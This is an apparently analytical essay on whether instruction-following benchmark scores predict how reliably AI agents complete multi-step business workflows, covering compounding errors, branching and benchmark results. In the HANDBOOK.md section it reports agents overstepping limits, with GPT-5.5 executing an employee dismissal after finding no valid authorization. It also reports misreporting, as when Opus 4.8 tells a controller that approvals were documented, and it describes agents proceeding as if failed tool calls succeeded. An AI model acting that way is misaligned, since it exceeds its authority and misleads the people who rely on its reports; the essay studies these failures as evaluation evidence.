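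Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried giving each model just one capability number. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. If this were exactly true, every benchmark would put the models in the same order. It fits most benchmarks with enough data fairly well, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an agent can fix real software bugs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse.

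Such departures matter most among the most capable models. The top ten in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is between four and five months of progress at the frontier's rate at the time, 0.55 units a year. A modest specialization in agent work could easily change their order.

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker links. It compares scores on general benchmarks, such as MMLU (knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics), with scores on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and the retail and airline parts of τ²-bench. The correlations were mostly weak, and most were negative. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

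This comparison is weaker evidence against a shared ranking than it seems. It used only twelve models, and fewer for some pairs of benchmarks because the scores came from developers' own reports. With twelve models, a correlation must be above about 0.58 or below about −0.58 to be distinguishable from zero. Most of the MMLU and GSM8K scores also fell between 80 and 90, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The general scores came from base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, while the agent scores came from the finished versions. Differences in that later training would weaken any correlation between the two. Finally, none of the general benchmarks tests how well models follow constraints.

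Qin and colleagues report a result that is more useful for the shop. They built a benchmark by cutting successful agent runs into multiple-choice and fill-in questions, many of which show the first steps of a run and ask for the next plan or command. Base models' scores on these questions correlated strongly with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the coding questions draw on the same wider collection of bugs as SWE-bench Verified, which may have inflated the correlation, but scores on the web research questions correlated strongly too. The comparison excludes at least four of the twelve models because they had no public base version.

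A static question may therefore predict agent scores reasonably well if it resembles part of the agent's work. The shop would probably learn more about its agent from fifty prompts containing half-finished refund conversations than from IFEval, although FlowBench showed that pasted histories can mislead a developer about details such as the best format for a procedure.

### Nine settings with both kinds of score

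Xue and colleagues ran the same eight models on CCR-Bench's constraint tests and its workflows, so the two sets of scores can be compared directly. They ran Qwen3-32B both with and without reasoning, which makes nine settings. The ranks below are calculated from their published scores, with 1 as the best. Two settings tied on workflow success and share a rank of 5.5.

| Model | Prompts with every constraint met | Share of constraints met | Workflow success |
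|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| o3-mini | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| QwQ-32B | 3 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 6 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 8 | 8 | 9 |

For strict constraint success and workflow success, the squared differences in rank add up to 92.5, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 92.5) / (9 × 80) ≈ 0.23.

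For the share of constraints met, the squared rank differences add up to 44.5, and ρ is about 0.63. At first glance, this lenient score predicts workflow success fairly well, while a strict constraint score is nearly useless for predicting it.

Nine settings are too few to support that conclusion. Gemini contributes 64 of the 92.5 in summed squared rank differences, because it came last on strict constraint success and first on the workflows. Without Gemini, the correlations are about 0.75 for the strict score and 0.54 for the lenient one, which makes the strict score the better predictor. With all nine settings, the 95% confidence intervals run from roughly −0.5 to 0.8 for the strict score and from −0.1 to 0.9 for the lenient one. These intervals also assume that the settings are independent, but four are Qwen models and two are DeepSeek models.

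The strict ranking is also fragile. There were only 64 prompts, and four of the settings passed about six each, so one more success could have moved any of those four from eighth place to fifth.

CCR-Bench also grades its 40 medical tasks constraint by constraint, which allows a check. On these tasks, the strict score correlates with workflow success at about 0.5 and the lenient score at about 0.3, which reverses the original pattern. Strict scores on the medical tasks have about zero correlation with strict scores on the 64 general prompts, again mainly because of Gemini, which came first on the medical tasks. If scores on two sets of constraints in one benchmark can be uncorrelated, a low correlation between constraint scores and workflow scores is not evidence that workflows need a separate ability.

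### Current models have outgrown the obvious comparison

A larger comparison would correlate scores on IFBench and a version of τ-bench across many recent models of similar general ability. It would now show little about the leading models, because their scores are too close together. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs benchmarks on new models, removed IFBench from its overall index because the test no longer separated the leading models. It also replaced the telecom part of τ²-bench with a harder banking test from τ³-bench. On its *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* page, the top three models score 99.1%, 99.1% and 98.8%. Two of the three are "Flash" models, a name developers usually give to smaller and cheaper versions, so the order at the top does not reflect overall strength.

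When almost every model scores near 99% on a test, small chance differences decide the ranks, and the test's correlation with any other test tends toward zero even if both measure the same ability. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a later version of the index that contains neither IFBench nor any version of τ-bench.

For now, a team could reasonably use constraint scores to rule out weak models, but it has much less reason to use them to choose between two strong ones.

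### A good rank can still mean frequent failure

Even if constraint scores predicted the workflow ranking perfectly, a shop choosing an agent to handle refunds still wouldn't know whether the top model was good enough. Three agents would rank the same whether they completed 99%, 98% and 97% of refunds or 30%, 20% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro led CCR-Bench's workflows with a success rate of 70%. At that rate, an agent handling 1,000 refunds a day would get 300 wrong.

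High scores also need careful interpretation. GPT-5 scores 95.9% on IFEval, but *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) points to evidence that rewording a prompt can change a model's performance considerably, and customers won't phrase requests the way the benchmark did. In the XFlow tests, policy breaches were frequent on the telecom tasks despite a near-perfect completion score.

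Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the gap between the top models is shrinking and that competition is moving toward cost, reliability and practical usefulness. As the gap shrinks, the shop gains less from knowing how the models rank. It needs to know how often each model mishandles a refund under the shop's policy, which it can learn only by running each one on the same refunds many times.

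## Is the added difficulty control of the workflow or only length?

Suppose the shop runs that test and its best agent completes 60% of refunds. The shop might conclude that the agent is bad at controlling a workflow. But if a refund takes ten steps, and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it will get all ten right with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

provided its errors are independent. On this explanation, a workflow is a long list of small instructions, and the agent fails because it has many chances to slip. Strict success has the same effect on a constraint test. A model that meets each constraint 95% of the time will satisfy all ten constraints on one email about 60% of the time, without any database or branch.

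*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses the same arithmetic to work out how long a task a model can finish. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of a perfect run falls to s after

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For an even chance (s = 0.5), this gives about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A workflow score can therefore rise sharply because the model has become slightly more accurate at everything, with no particular improvement at branches or at tracking state.

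The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that a single error makes the attempt fail. Real errors don't fit these assumptions well, even in a single response. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), 15 models given eight constraints met each one 40.7% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. If errors were independent, the second figure would be below 0.1%. Averaging over strong and weak models probably explains part of the difference. The success rate per constraint also fell as constraints were added, from about 72% for one constraint to 41% for eight, so a rising error rate isn't unique to workflows.

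Success at one step can also make the next one easier. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of models had to cut the correct wires according to a manual. They succeeded 79% of the time when the task required one cut. If the cuts were independent, that rate would predict 31% success for five cuts, but the teams reached 52%, apparently because a team that had worked out how to make one cut could use the same method again.

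Length is still a problem for recent models. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models build simulated 3D worlds in code, and on one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was roughly a fifth of its score on short tasks. The decline was much smaller when the same model ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI harness. But a decline with length doesn't identify the cause, and CCR-Bench's lower scores on longer chains of tool calls could be due to either length alone or the difficulty of controlling the workflow.

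A better test holds length constant. If only length matters, success then shouldn't depend on how many branches a task has, what the records contain at the start or what the model did earlier. Zhang and colleagues found one counterexample. Their purchasing agent repeated finished steps far more often when they deleted its earlier receipt from the history.

### A running total

The main experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* removes nearly everything from a long task except its length. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn gives a word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total. The model doesn't have to plan, know any facts or choose a branch.

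All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B without reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake. This may be partly because the first step is the easiest, since the total starts at zero, but accuracy on individual turns also kept falling later in the task.

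To separate the self-conditioning effect from the effect of length, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Adding errors to the history reduced it further. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but they too became less accurate as the share of errors rose. Length can't explain these further declines because the task and the number of turns stayed the same.

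Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, so the effect may matter little for current agents that reason before each step. A follow-up on Qwen3 models, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), compares the inserted history with irrelevant text, a control that the original lacked. It also reports that a counter stayed accurate when the model wrote it out, and cites another study, with 196 dependent tool calls, in which a count that the model kept only implicitly went wrong.

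Errors can also carry forward through the records. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) calls this "history error accumulation", where later steps treat an early mistake as correct. A refund agent might misread order 4417 as 4471, then look up, cancel and refund the wrong order, with each step following correctly from the one before. Reasoning carefully about the next step won't help unless the agent also rechecks the order number. The running-total experiment doesn't measure this, because its score for a single turn counts a correct addition to a wrong total as correct.

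### The same instruction in one message or several

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* tested 15 models on 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving math problems. The models received each instruction in its original form, as a bulleted list of pieces in one message, and with the pieces spread over several turns. The models kept 95.1% of their original performance with the bulleted list, so rewording the instructions did little harm. Spreading the pieces over several turns lowered performance by an average of 39%.

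A fixed chance of error at each turn can't easily explain that drop. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* split 31 of the instructions into two to eight pieces, and the number of pieces made little difference. If each extra turn had added risk, eight pieces would have caused a much larger drop than two. The scoring also favored longer conversations, because the paper credits a model with its best answer from any turn.

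A further test ended the conversation with a message that repeated every piece. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 with the bulleted list, 59.1 when the pieces arrived over several turns and 76.6 after the repetition. The last message put all the requirements in one place, as the bulleted list did, so the remaining gap of about 14 points must come from the earlier conversation. The researchers found that models often answered too early, guessed the missing details and then relied too heavily on those guesses. This is a plausible cause, but the experiment had no equally long conversation without bad answers, so length may account for some of the gap.

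The reasoning models OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much here as the other models, perhaps because their longer replies contained more assumptions. Each turn of the running-total task gave exact instructions, while here the model had to detect that something was missing.

These were models from 2025 and earlier. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the same team later tested newer models and found the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar drop in question-answering models with and without a search tool. The search systems' performance dropped partly because splitting a question changed what the search returned.

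Extra turns don't always hurt. In *SWE-IF* (2025), coding models followed the same instructions better over several turns than all at once, although how well their code worked didn't improve in the same way. The later turns asked for revisions to existing code, so the models could concentrate on one new instruction at a time. The harm in the other experiment seems to come more from acting on incomplete information than from the number of messages. A refund agent makes the same kind of mistake when it cancels an order before checking whether the order has shipped.

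### Continuing from the agent's own code

*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on the same requests with and without the agents' own earlier work. The benchmark has 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each, 227 rounds in all. In one task, the agent builds a tool for processing data files. Round 5 changes how the tool computes checksums, and round 10 replaces a field that this change introduced. The tests after each round check every requirement still in force, so an agent fails if it adds the new feature but breaks an old one.

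For the single-round score (SR), software installs a correct solution to all the earlier rounds, and the agent carries out just one more. For the continued score (MT@4), the agent keeps working on its own code. An attempt stops at its first failed round, and every later round scores zero. The agent makes four attempts at a task of N rounds, and its score is

(1/N) × Σᵢ maxₐ r(a, i),

where r(a, i) is 1 if attempt a passed round i and all the rounds before it. A round therefore counts if any of the four attempts got through it. MT@4 is the average over tasks.

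Twelve of the 13 agents scored 22 to 40 points higher when they started from the correct code. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest single-round score, 78.9, but came third on continued work with 44.0. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the accumulated state of the agent's own code.

But stopping at the first failure would produce a large gap even if the agent's code were as good as the reference solution. Suppose an agent passes each round with probability p, no matter who wrote the earlier code. It then gets through round i with probability pⁱ. On a nine-round task, which is about the average length, one attempt has an expected score of

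(p + p² + … + p⁹) / 9.

For p = 0.789, this is 37%. If the agent makes four attempts and their failures are independent, each pⁱ becomes 1 − (1 − pⁱ)⁴, and the expected score rises to 74%. If all four attempts fail at the same round because it is too hard, the score stays at 37%. The table gives both figures for five of the agents, treating every task as nine rounds long.

| Agent | Single-round score | Expected if all attempts fail at the same round | Expected if failures are independent | Observed MT@4 |
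|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 37 | 74 | 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | 33 | 69 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4 | 30 | 64 | 52.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9 | 19 | 45 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.1 | 9 | 23 | 4.6 |

For the first four agents, the observed score lies between the two estimates. Multiplied errors could therefore explain the whole gap, including the 35 points that Opus 4.6 lost. Qwen3.5-397B scored below both estimates, but this may be because the opening rounds are unusually hard. On average, agents failed the first round of 53% of the tasks in all four attempts, before they had any earlier code of their own to break.

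The paper's other evidence has similar problems. The continued score keeps falling from round 3 to round 8 while the single-round score stays between 52% and 57%, but a score that stops at the first failure can only fall as a task goes on. Shen and colleagues also report that agents could solve 57% of their failed rounds when given correct code to start from. That percentage is based on 21,234 failed rounds, but the paper lists only 3,342 failed attempts. Each attempt can fail only once, so the agents must never have reached most of those rounds.

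The change in ranking is weak evidence too. Opus 4.6 led Opus 4.7 by about five rounds out of 227 on the single-round score, but trailed it by the equivalent of fewer than three tasks out of 26 on continued work.

Some failures did come from the agents' earlier work. In rounds that corrected existing behavior, the agent broke something that had previously worked in 11.2% of classified failures, compared with 2.4% in rounds that added features. To measure the total effect of earlier work, one could compare the success of attempts that reached, say, round 6 with the same agents' success on the same tasks when starting from correct code. The published counts don't allow this comparison because they include resumed and fragmented runs. Even with suitable counts, the comparison would mix the effect of the code with the effect of length, because an agent continuing its own work has a much longer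 session behind it.

### Branches at equal length

Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, varied the number of choices while keeping the number of steps the same. They had models follow a finite-state machine, which is a procedure of the form

M = (Q, Σ, δ, q₀).

Q is the set of states, Σ the set of actions, and q₀ the starting state. The function δ gives the next state for each combination of state and action. The states and actions were ordinary words paired at random, so the action "red" might lead from "cat" to "desk". The prompt listed all the rules, and each turn gave the next action.

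Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested on two machines with 80 rules each. It was still on the correct path after 50 steps every time when the machine had 40 states with two actions each, but only about half the time when it had two states with 40 actions each. The tasks had equal numbers of steps and rules, so the difference must come from how the rules were arranged.

The effect on each step was small, however. A model with a 50% chance of completing 50 steps gets each one right with probability 0.5^(1/50), or about 98.6%. The wider choice caused an error rate of about 1.4% per step, which over 50 steps made the model fail half the time. The model may have looked up the wrong rule more often than that, since with only two states a wrong rule sometimes gives the right answer. The added difficulty can therefore come from both control and length, because branches produce the errors and a longer task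 gives them more chances to occur.

This branching is still simple. The model has to find the right line among 40 similar ones, and Samiei and colleagues suggest that its errors come from this search. The model never has to discover a missing fact, such as whether an order has shipped.

*TOD-ProcBench* (Ghazarian, Gullapalli et al., 2025) uses more realistic rules from customer service, with up to four levels of nested conditions. For example, an agent handling a return must check the customer's membership level and, if it is silver, apply a six-month limit. The benchmark cuts human-written conversations off at 6,953 points, and at each point the model must identify the relevant rule and the next action. Because the histories are fixed, a model's mistakes never carry forward.

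Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of six models, found the right rule 82.7% of the time but got both the rule and the action right only 39.5% of the time. Each question covers a single step, so errors compounding over a long task can't explain the low score. The model's accuracy also changed little over the conversation, from 38.8% in the first third to 38.3% in the middle and 41.6% in the last third. Smaller models improved later in the conversation, when they had more information.

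It's less clear that the conditions caused the difficulty. Many of the 30 possible actions apply in overlapping circumstances, and only the next action in the recorded workflow counts as correct. Ghazarian and colleagues also rewrote the nested rules as flat lists, but three of the six models did best with the nested version, so nested formatting doesn't seem to be the obstacle. The flat lists still contain the same conditions, though. Comparing rules that have one condition with rules that have four would better test whether conditions add difficulty.

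### Starting with the wrong records

ClawForge has 362 command-line tasks drawn from 17 scenarios, and each task starts with records already in place. In one scenario, the agent learns that something is wrong with the preparations for a software release in Seattle. It has to find and retire an outdated task, create the correct one and add a meeting to the calendar. In another, the preparations for a New York release are half finished, and the agent must add a missing file and send an email without disturbing the rest.

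Lai and colleagues found that seven models avoided creating duplicates in 95% to 100% of the tasks designed to test this. On tasks like the Seattle one, which required replacing a wrong record, the best model succeeded only about 17% of the time. A common failure was to retire the old task without creating the new one, or to create the new one without retiring the old.

Length explains these results poorly. On average, the models completed 41% of the tasks whose reference solution took five steps. If every step carried the same independent risk of failure, they should have completed about 29% of the seven-step tasks and 20% of the nine-step ones. They completed 41% of the seven-step tasks and 31% of the nine-step ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better on eight-step tasks (70%) than on seven-step ones (31%).

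A task's requirements evidently affected difficulty more than one or two extra steps did. But the scenarios differ in content as well as in their starting records, and Lai and colleagues did not run the same scenario with both clean and faulty records. We therefore can't tell from the results how much of the difficulty came from the faulty records and how much from the work needed to fix them.

### Varying one cause at a time

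The table shows what each of these comparisons can isolate.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | What this isolates | What remains mixed together or untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | Correct and faulty histories at turn 100 | The model's own earlier errors | Branches and outside records are absent |
| Split instructions | One message and several | Receiving information gradually | Conversation length and earlier bad answers |
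| EvoCode-Bench | Reference code and the agent's own | The overall effect of continuing its own work | Code quality, session length and stopping at the first failure |
| Finite-state machine | Few and many actions per state | The number of options at each step | The model never has to find out a fact |
| TOD-ProcBench | Early and late points in fixed conversations | The length of a correct history | The effect of the conditions themselves |
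| ClawForge | Scenarios with different starting records | No single cause | Starting records and the work required |

None of them varies branching and carried-over errors separately in a workflow of fixed length. The refund shop could do this with four versions of a twelve-step refund. The agent would make the same lookups in all four, but the results would determine the next step in only two. All four would need the same number of tool calls and roughly the same amount of text.

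To vary the errors, the shop would let an agent work until it made a mistake, then copy the run at that point. One copy would continue with the mistake in the records and the history. In the other, software would correct the mistake in both places before the agent continued. Both copies would have the same number of steps completed and the same number remaining.

Strict success would be the wrong measure for this experiment. Under that measure, one mistake fails the whole attempt, so the mistake's later effects can't change the score. Scoring in the shop would instead have to be based on whether the agent's next few steps were right given the records as they stood after the mistake, and the right step might be to repair it.

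If only length matters, the agent should do equally well in all four versions. If branches matter by themselves, it should do worse in the versions with branches, even the corrected ones. If its own errors matter, it should do worse in the uncorrected versions, even those without branches. Errors might also do more harm when there are branches, since a wrong shipping status could send the agent into the wrong procedure.

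To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two versions with success rates near 50%, the shop would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.1² ≈ 390

independent runs of each. It should also repeat the experiment with and without reasoning, because reasoning removed the effect of past errors in the running-total task but did nothing for models that had guessed at missing information.

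## What failed workflows show that a checked response cannot

Even without that experiment, the trajectories of failed attempts offer some evidence of what went wrong. An agent that pays out $620 without a manager's approval may have misunderstood the $500 rule, which a short constraint test can reveal. Alternatively, it may be able to state the rule but pay the money anyway. That failure is much harder to detect with a constraint test, because the model can only answer.

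Three benchmarks from 2026 show both problems and some others. Their percentages aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks use different tasks, numbers of checks and models.

### Sixty-five office jobs

In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) gave agents 65 jobs at ten fictional companies in finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. The team works at Surge AI, which produces data and tests for AI models. A typical request is about 50 words and reads like a message from a colleague, such as "handle the unread emails from today according to the SOP". The rules are in a handbook of 20 to 124 pages, which the agent has to find among the company's files. The agent also has email, chat, a calendar and other services, and averages about 30 tool calls per job.

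Experts in each industry wrote ten base handbooks, and every job uses an altered version of one of them. A lab result might stay valid for six months in one version and twelve in another, so a model can't rely on a policy it remembers. When the agent stops, small programs check the files, messages and other records it has left. Of the 824 checks, about 13 per job, 592 look for something the handbook required and 232 for something it prohibited. An attempt must pass every check to count as a pass.

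In one job, a university employee asks the agent to schedule exit interviews. The agent has to use the ticket system and a 41-page handbook to work out who needs one, apply changes the handbook's author emailed, respect the times departing staff requested, and find gaps in a calendar with 283 events. Three of the eight checks test for the three correct interviews. The other five require that the calendar hold exactly 286 events and that the mailbox, staff roster and tickets be unchanged.

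A long constraint test could cover much of this job by putting the handbook, emails, tickets and calendar in the prompt and using a program to check the names and times in the reply. But an agent that worked out the right schedule and then emailed the departing staff without being asked would pass that test and fail HANDBOOK.md.

Panavas and colleagues ran every job four times with each of 30 model configurations. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting led with 36.2%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 23.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 21.9%. These models are no longer the newest, as Surge AI's legal-work benchmark *DAYJOB* lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

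### One failed check

For the models available in June, before Fable 5, Panavas and colleagues also counted attempts that failed no more than one check. By this measure, Opus 4.8's score rose from 21.9% to about 46%, so nearly a third of its failed attempts had failed only one check. GPT-5.5 had almost the same strict score, 21.5%, but its score rose only to about 32% because most of its failed attempts had failed more than one check.

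Partial scores on a list of checks like this are hard to interpret, partly because one mistake can fail more than one check. In the exit-interview job, an agent that schedules an interview at the wrong time fails one check, but an agent that leaves the interview out fails two, because the interview is missing and the calendar's total of 285 events is also wrong. An agent that did nothing would pass four of the eight checks, since the mailbox, roster and tickets would be untouched.

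The lenient score also treats all checks alike. Panavas and colleagues say that the missed check is often a control, such as an approval or a hold, but they don't give a count.

### An order from someone without the authority

Panavas and colleagues read failed trajectories from several models and describe four recurring patterns. They don't report how many trajectories they read or how often each pattern occurred, so the cases show how agents can fail but not how frequently.

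In the clearest case, the agent's inbox contains an order from the vice president of administration to dismiss an employee immediately. The university's handbook allows only the HR director and the employee relations specialist to authorize an involuntary termination, so the correct response is to hold the request and refer it to one of them.

GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every attempt the team examined. It filed the ticket, revoked the employee's access, requested the final pay, announced the departure in the company chat and updated the roster. In one attempt at the highest reasoning setting, it searched for written authorization from the two people named in the handbook, noted that there was none, and went ahead.

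That attempt is strong evidence against a simple misunderstanding, because GPT-5.5 had found the rule, knew whose permission it needed and looked in the right place. It would probably have passed a short constraint test containing the rule, the sender's job title and the question "may you proceed?", and the university would have trusted the agent more as a result.

A test with a pasted history might have done better. The records contain all the information needed to decide the case before the agent changes anything, so a test writer could put the handbook extract, the email and the failed search in a prompt and ask for the next tool call. But the writer would have to suspect that the agent could go wrong at this point. A live run doesn't depend on that suspicion, and it also shows how far the mistake goes. Here the agent changed four or five different records without stopping.

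The agent's standing instructions may have contributed, since they tell it not to ask the user for more information, which could push a model toward finishing the job. The agent could still have contacted the HR director by email or chat, so the instruction doesn't excuse the dismissal. But it might make this kind of failure more common in the benchmark than in an office where the agent can ask its user a question.

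### A check that went wrong halfway

At one of the finance companies, any item over $5,000 in a holding account needs a manager's approval in a particular chat channel. One $7,500 item has an approval message, but the junior analyst who spent the money posted it, and the rule is meant to stop people from approving their own spending.

Opus 4.8, again at the highest reasoning setting, flagged the item, found the message and looked up five chat users to see who had written it. In its reasoning, it then mistook the analyst's account for that of Marcus Vance, the finance controller. It cleared the item and wrote to Vance that every item over $5,000 had documented approval.

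Panavas and colleagues classify Opus 4.8's failure as a check that an agent runs and then ignores, but that description better fits GPT-5.5's dismissal, since GPT-5.5 got a clear result and acted against it. Opus 4.8 got the result wrong and then applied the approval rule to that false fact, so the rule did govern its action.

A static test might catch this error, because it happened while the model was reasoning about information it already had. A prompt could list the five profiles and the message and ask whether the approval is valid. If Opus 4.8 sometimes mixed up the accounts there too, the finance company would know to have software look up the job title. If it never did, the cause would more likely be something else in the job, such as the number of other items the model was handling at once.

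### A file the agent never opened

A specialty pharmacy asks insurers to approve treatments in advance. Its handbook requires the patient's lab results to be no more than six months old, and the agent must put the request on hold if they aren't. In one job, dated March 30, 2026, the lab had collected the sample on September 29, 2025, so the result had expired the day before. The collection date is in the file's name, but Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request to the insurer without opening the file.

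A constraint test would have trouble catching this. To ask whether the lab result is still valid, the test writer has to put its date in the prompt, which does the step Gemini skipped and leaves the model only to count the months. The test writer could instead paste in a history and ask for the next tool call, but one call wouldn't show whether the agent had skipped the check, because it might reasonably read the insurance form first and the lab result afterward. The agent has skipped the check only if it reaches the point of sending the request and still hasn't looked at the lab result, and a test writer can establish that only from the whole trajectory.

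It is also unclear whether Gemini misunderstood the rule, because it never got as far as applying it. Asking the model about the rule afterward would help. If it could explain that an expired result requires a hold, rewording the pharmacy's handbook would be unlikely to fix the problem.

### Why the rule loses its hold

Panavas and colleagues think the failures they observed share a cause: the agent treats the handbook as one more source of information, whose influence fades over turns and tool calls, when it should check every action against it. This explanation fits the pharmacy case fairly well, but it fits the dismissal less well, because GPT-5.5 had looked for the authorization shortly before acting without it. Testing the explanation would require placing the same rule at different distances from the same decision, which the benchmark doesn't do.

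Panavas and colleagues also have weaker evidence than it seems for their conclusion that reasoning helps unevenly. Higher reasoning settings raised Opus 4.8 by 3.0 percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 2.7 and Fable 5 by 2.0, made no difference to GPT-5.5, and lowered GLM 5.2 by 2.7. Each configuration made 260 attempts, so 3 points is about eight attempts, and differences of this size could easily be chance. The results do rule out a large benefit, such as a rise from 20% to 50%, for most of these models.

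To find out whether a model misunderstands a rule or fails to act on it, a researcher could use each failed run in three ways:

- Ask the model about the rule in a short prompt that states the relevant facts.
- Stop the run just before the mistake and ask the same question there, with the whole history in place.
- Let the run continue and see what the model does.

A model that gets the short question wrong doesn't understand the rule. If it goes wrong only when the history is included, it has lost track of the rule or the facts. If it answers correctly at that point in the history and then does the opposite, better wording won't solve the problem. The researcher would need several samples of each. Asking the question could also remind the model of the rule, so the continued run should start from a copy of the history without the question.

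### Twenty attempts at the same task

Running the same task repeatedly is another way to tell these problems apart. A model that has misunderstood a rule should fail nearly every time, so one that sometimes succeeds can evidently apply the rule.

ThinkingBox's 507 tasks are well suited to this because Li and colleagues had each model attempt every task 20 times. The tasks cover retail, hotel bookings, car insurance and two internal support desks. In one, an employee asks to be enrolled in their remaining onboarding courses. The agent has to check which courses they already have, add only the missing ones and leave the support ticket open until they have finished. The attempt fails if the agent enrolls them twice or closes the ticket early.

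Claude Opus 5 succeeds on 66.50% of attempts (pass@1) but completes only 47.53% of the tasks in all 20 attempts (pass^20). The drop is far larger for Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model. It succeeds on 51.70% of attempts and completes 89.35% of the tasks at least once (pass@20), but only 10.93% of them every time.

Those figures leave 78% of the tasks on which Qwen sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Its average success rate on them was

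(51.70 − 10.93) / (89.35 − 10.93) ≈ 52%.

On the typical task in this group, Qwen was about as likely to succeed as to fail, so its high pass@20 did not come from rare successes. Pass@20 alone could not show this, because a model with a 10% chance of completing a task would complete it at least once in 20 attempts 88% of the time.

The published error margins make it possible to compare more models. If a model has probability p of completing a task, two attempts at that task get different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p). Writing P for a model's pass@1 and s for its standard error across the 507 tasks, the average of this probability over all tasks is about

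2 × (P(1 − P) − 507s²) / 0.95,

where 0.95 corrects for having only 20 attempts per task. For Opus 5, this is 2 × (0.2228 − 0.1850) / 0.95, or about 8%.

| Model | Pass@1 | Chance that two attempts at the same task get different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 26% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 27% |

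Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same pass@1, but GPT-5.4's result on a given task is much less predictable. GPT-6 Astra fails more often than either, and when it fails a task once, it usually fails it again.

Constraint tests could be more useful for consistent failures than for intermittent ones. If GPT-6 Astra breaks the same insurance rule 20 times out of 20, a few short prompts about that rule may well reveal that the model misreads it. They may also reveal that the test writer made the mistake. The prompts would help less with Qwen, which succeeds on half of its attempts. It can probably answer a short question about the rule correctly, but about half of the shop's refunds would still go wrong.

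Some of the changing verdicts could instead be due to the simulated customer's messages, which vary between attempts. And because ThinkingBox grades the final records, an agent can occasionally pass without having followed the rule.

Scores also varied between businesses. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 68.62% of attempts in retail and 8.30% in car insurance. The average for the 14 models without extra training was 58.81% in retail and 33.18% in car insurance. Li and colleagues suggest that models do better in retail because they are more familiar with ordinary shopping procedures. That would fit the τ-bench result, where the retail score barely fell when Yao and colleagues deleted the policy. ThinkingBox's retail policy is also the shortest of the five, at 945 words, but length can't fully explain the gap, because models did better with the hotel policy than with the insurance policy, which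 is shorter. Opus 4.6's developer could not detect a gap this wide from a single instruction-following score.

### Errors from which the agent didn't recover

Li and colleagues sorted the failed attempts into four categories, using evidence such as error messages, tool calls and the agent's last reply. The shares are averages over the 14 models, and the examples apply each category to the refund shop.

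| Category | Share of failures | Example | Could a check of the final email catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | 79.9% | The request to open a return produces an error, and the agent carries on as if it had worked | No, if the email says the return is open |
| Wrong state update | 10.3% | The agent refunds another of the customer's orders | No, if the email names the right one |
| Incomplete user resolution | 7.0% | The agent never asks for a confirmation that it needs | Sometimes, if the email leaves the matter open |
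| No state-changing action | 2.9% | The agent looks everything up but never opens the return | No, if the email says the return is open |

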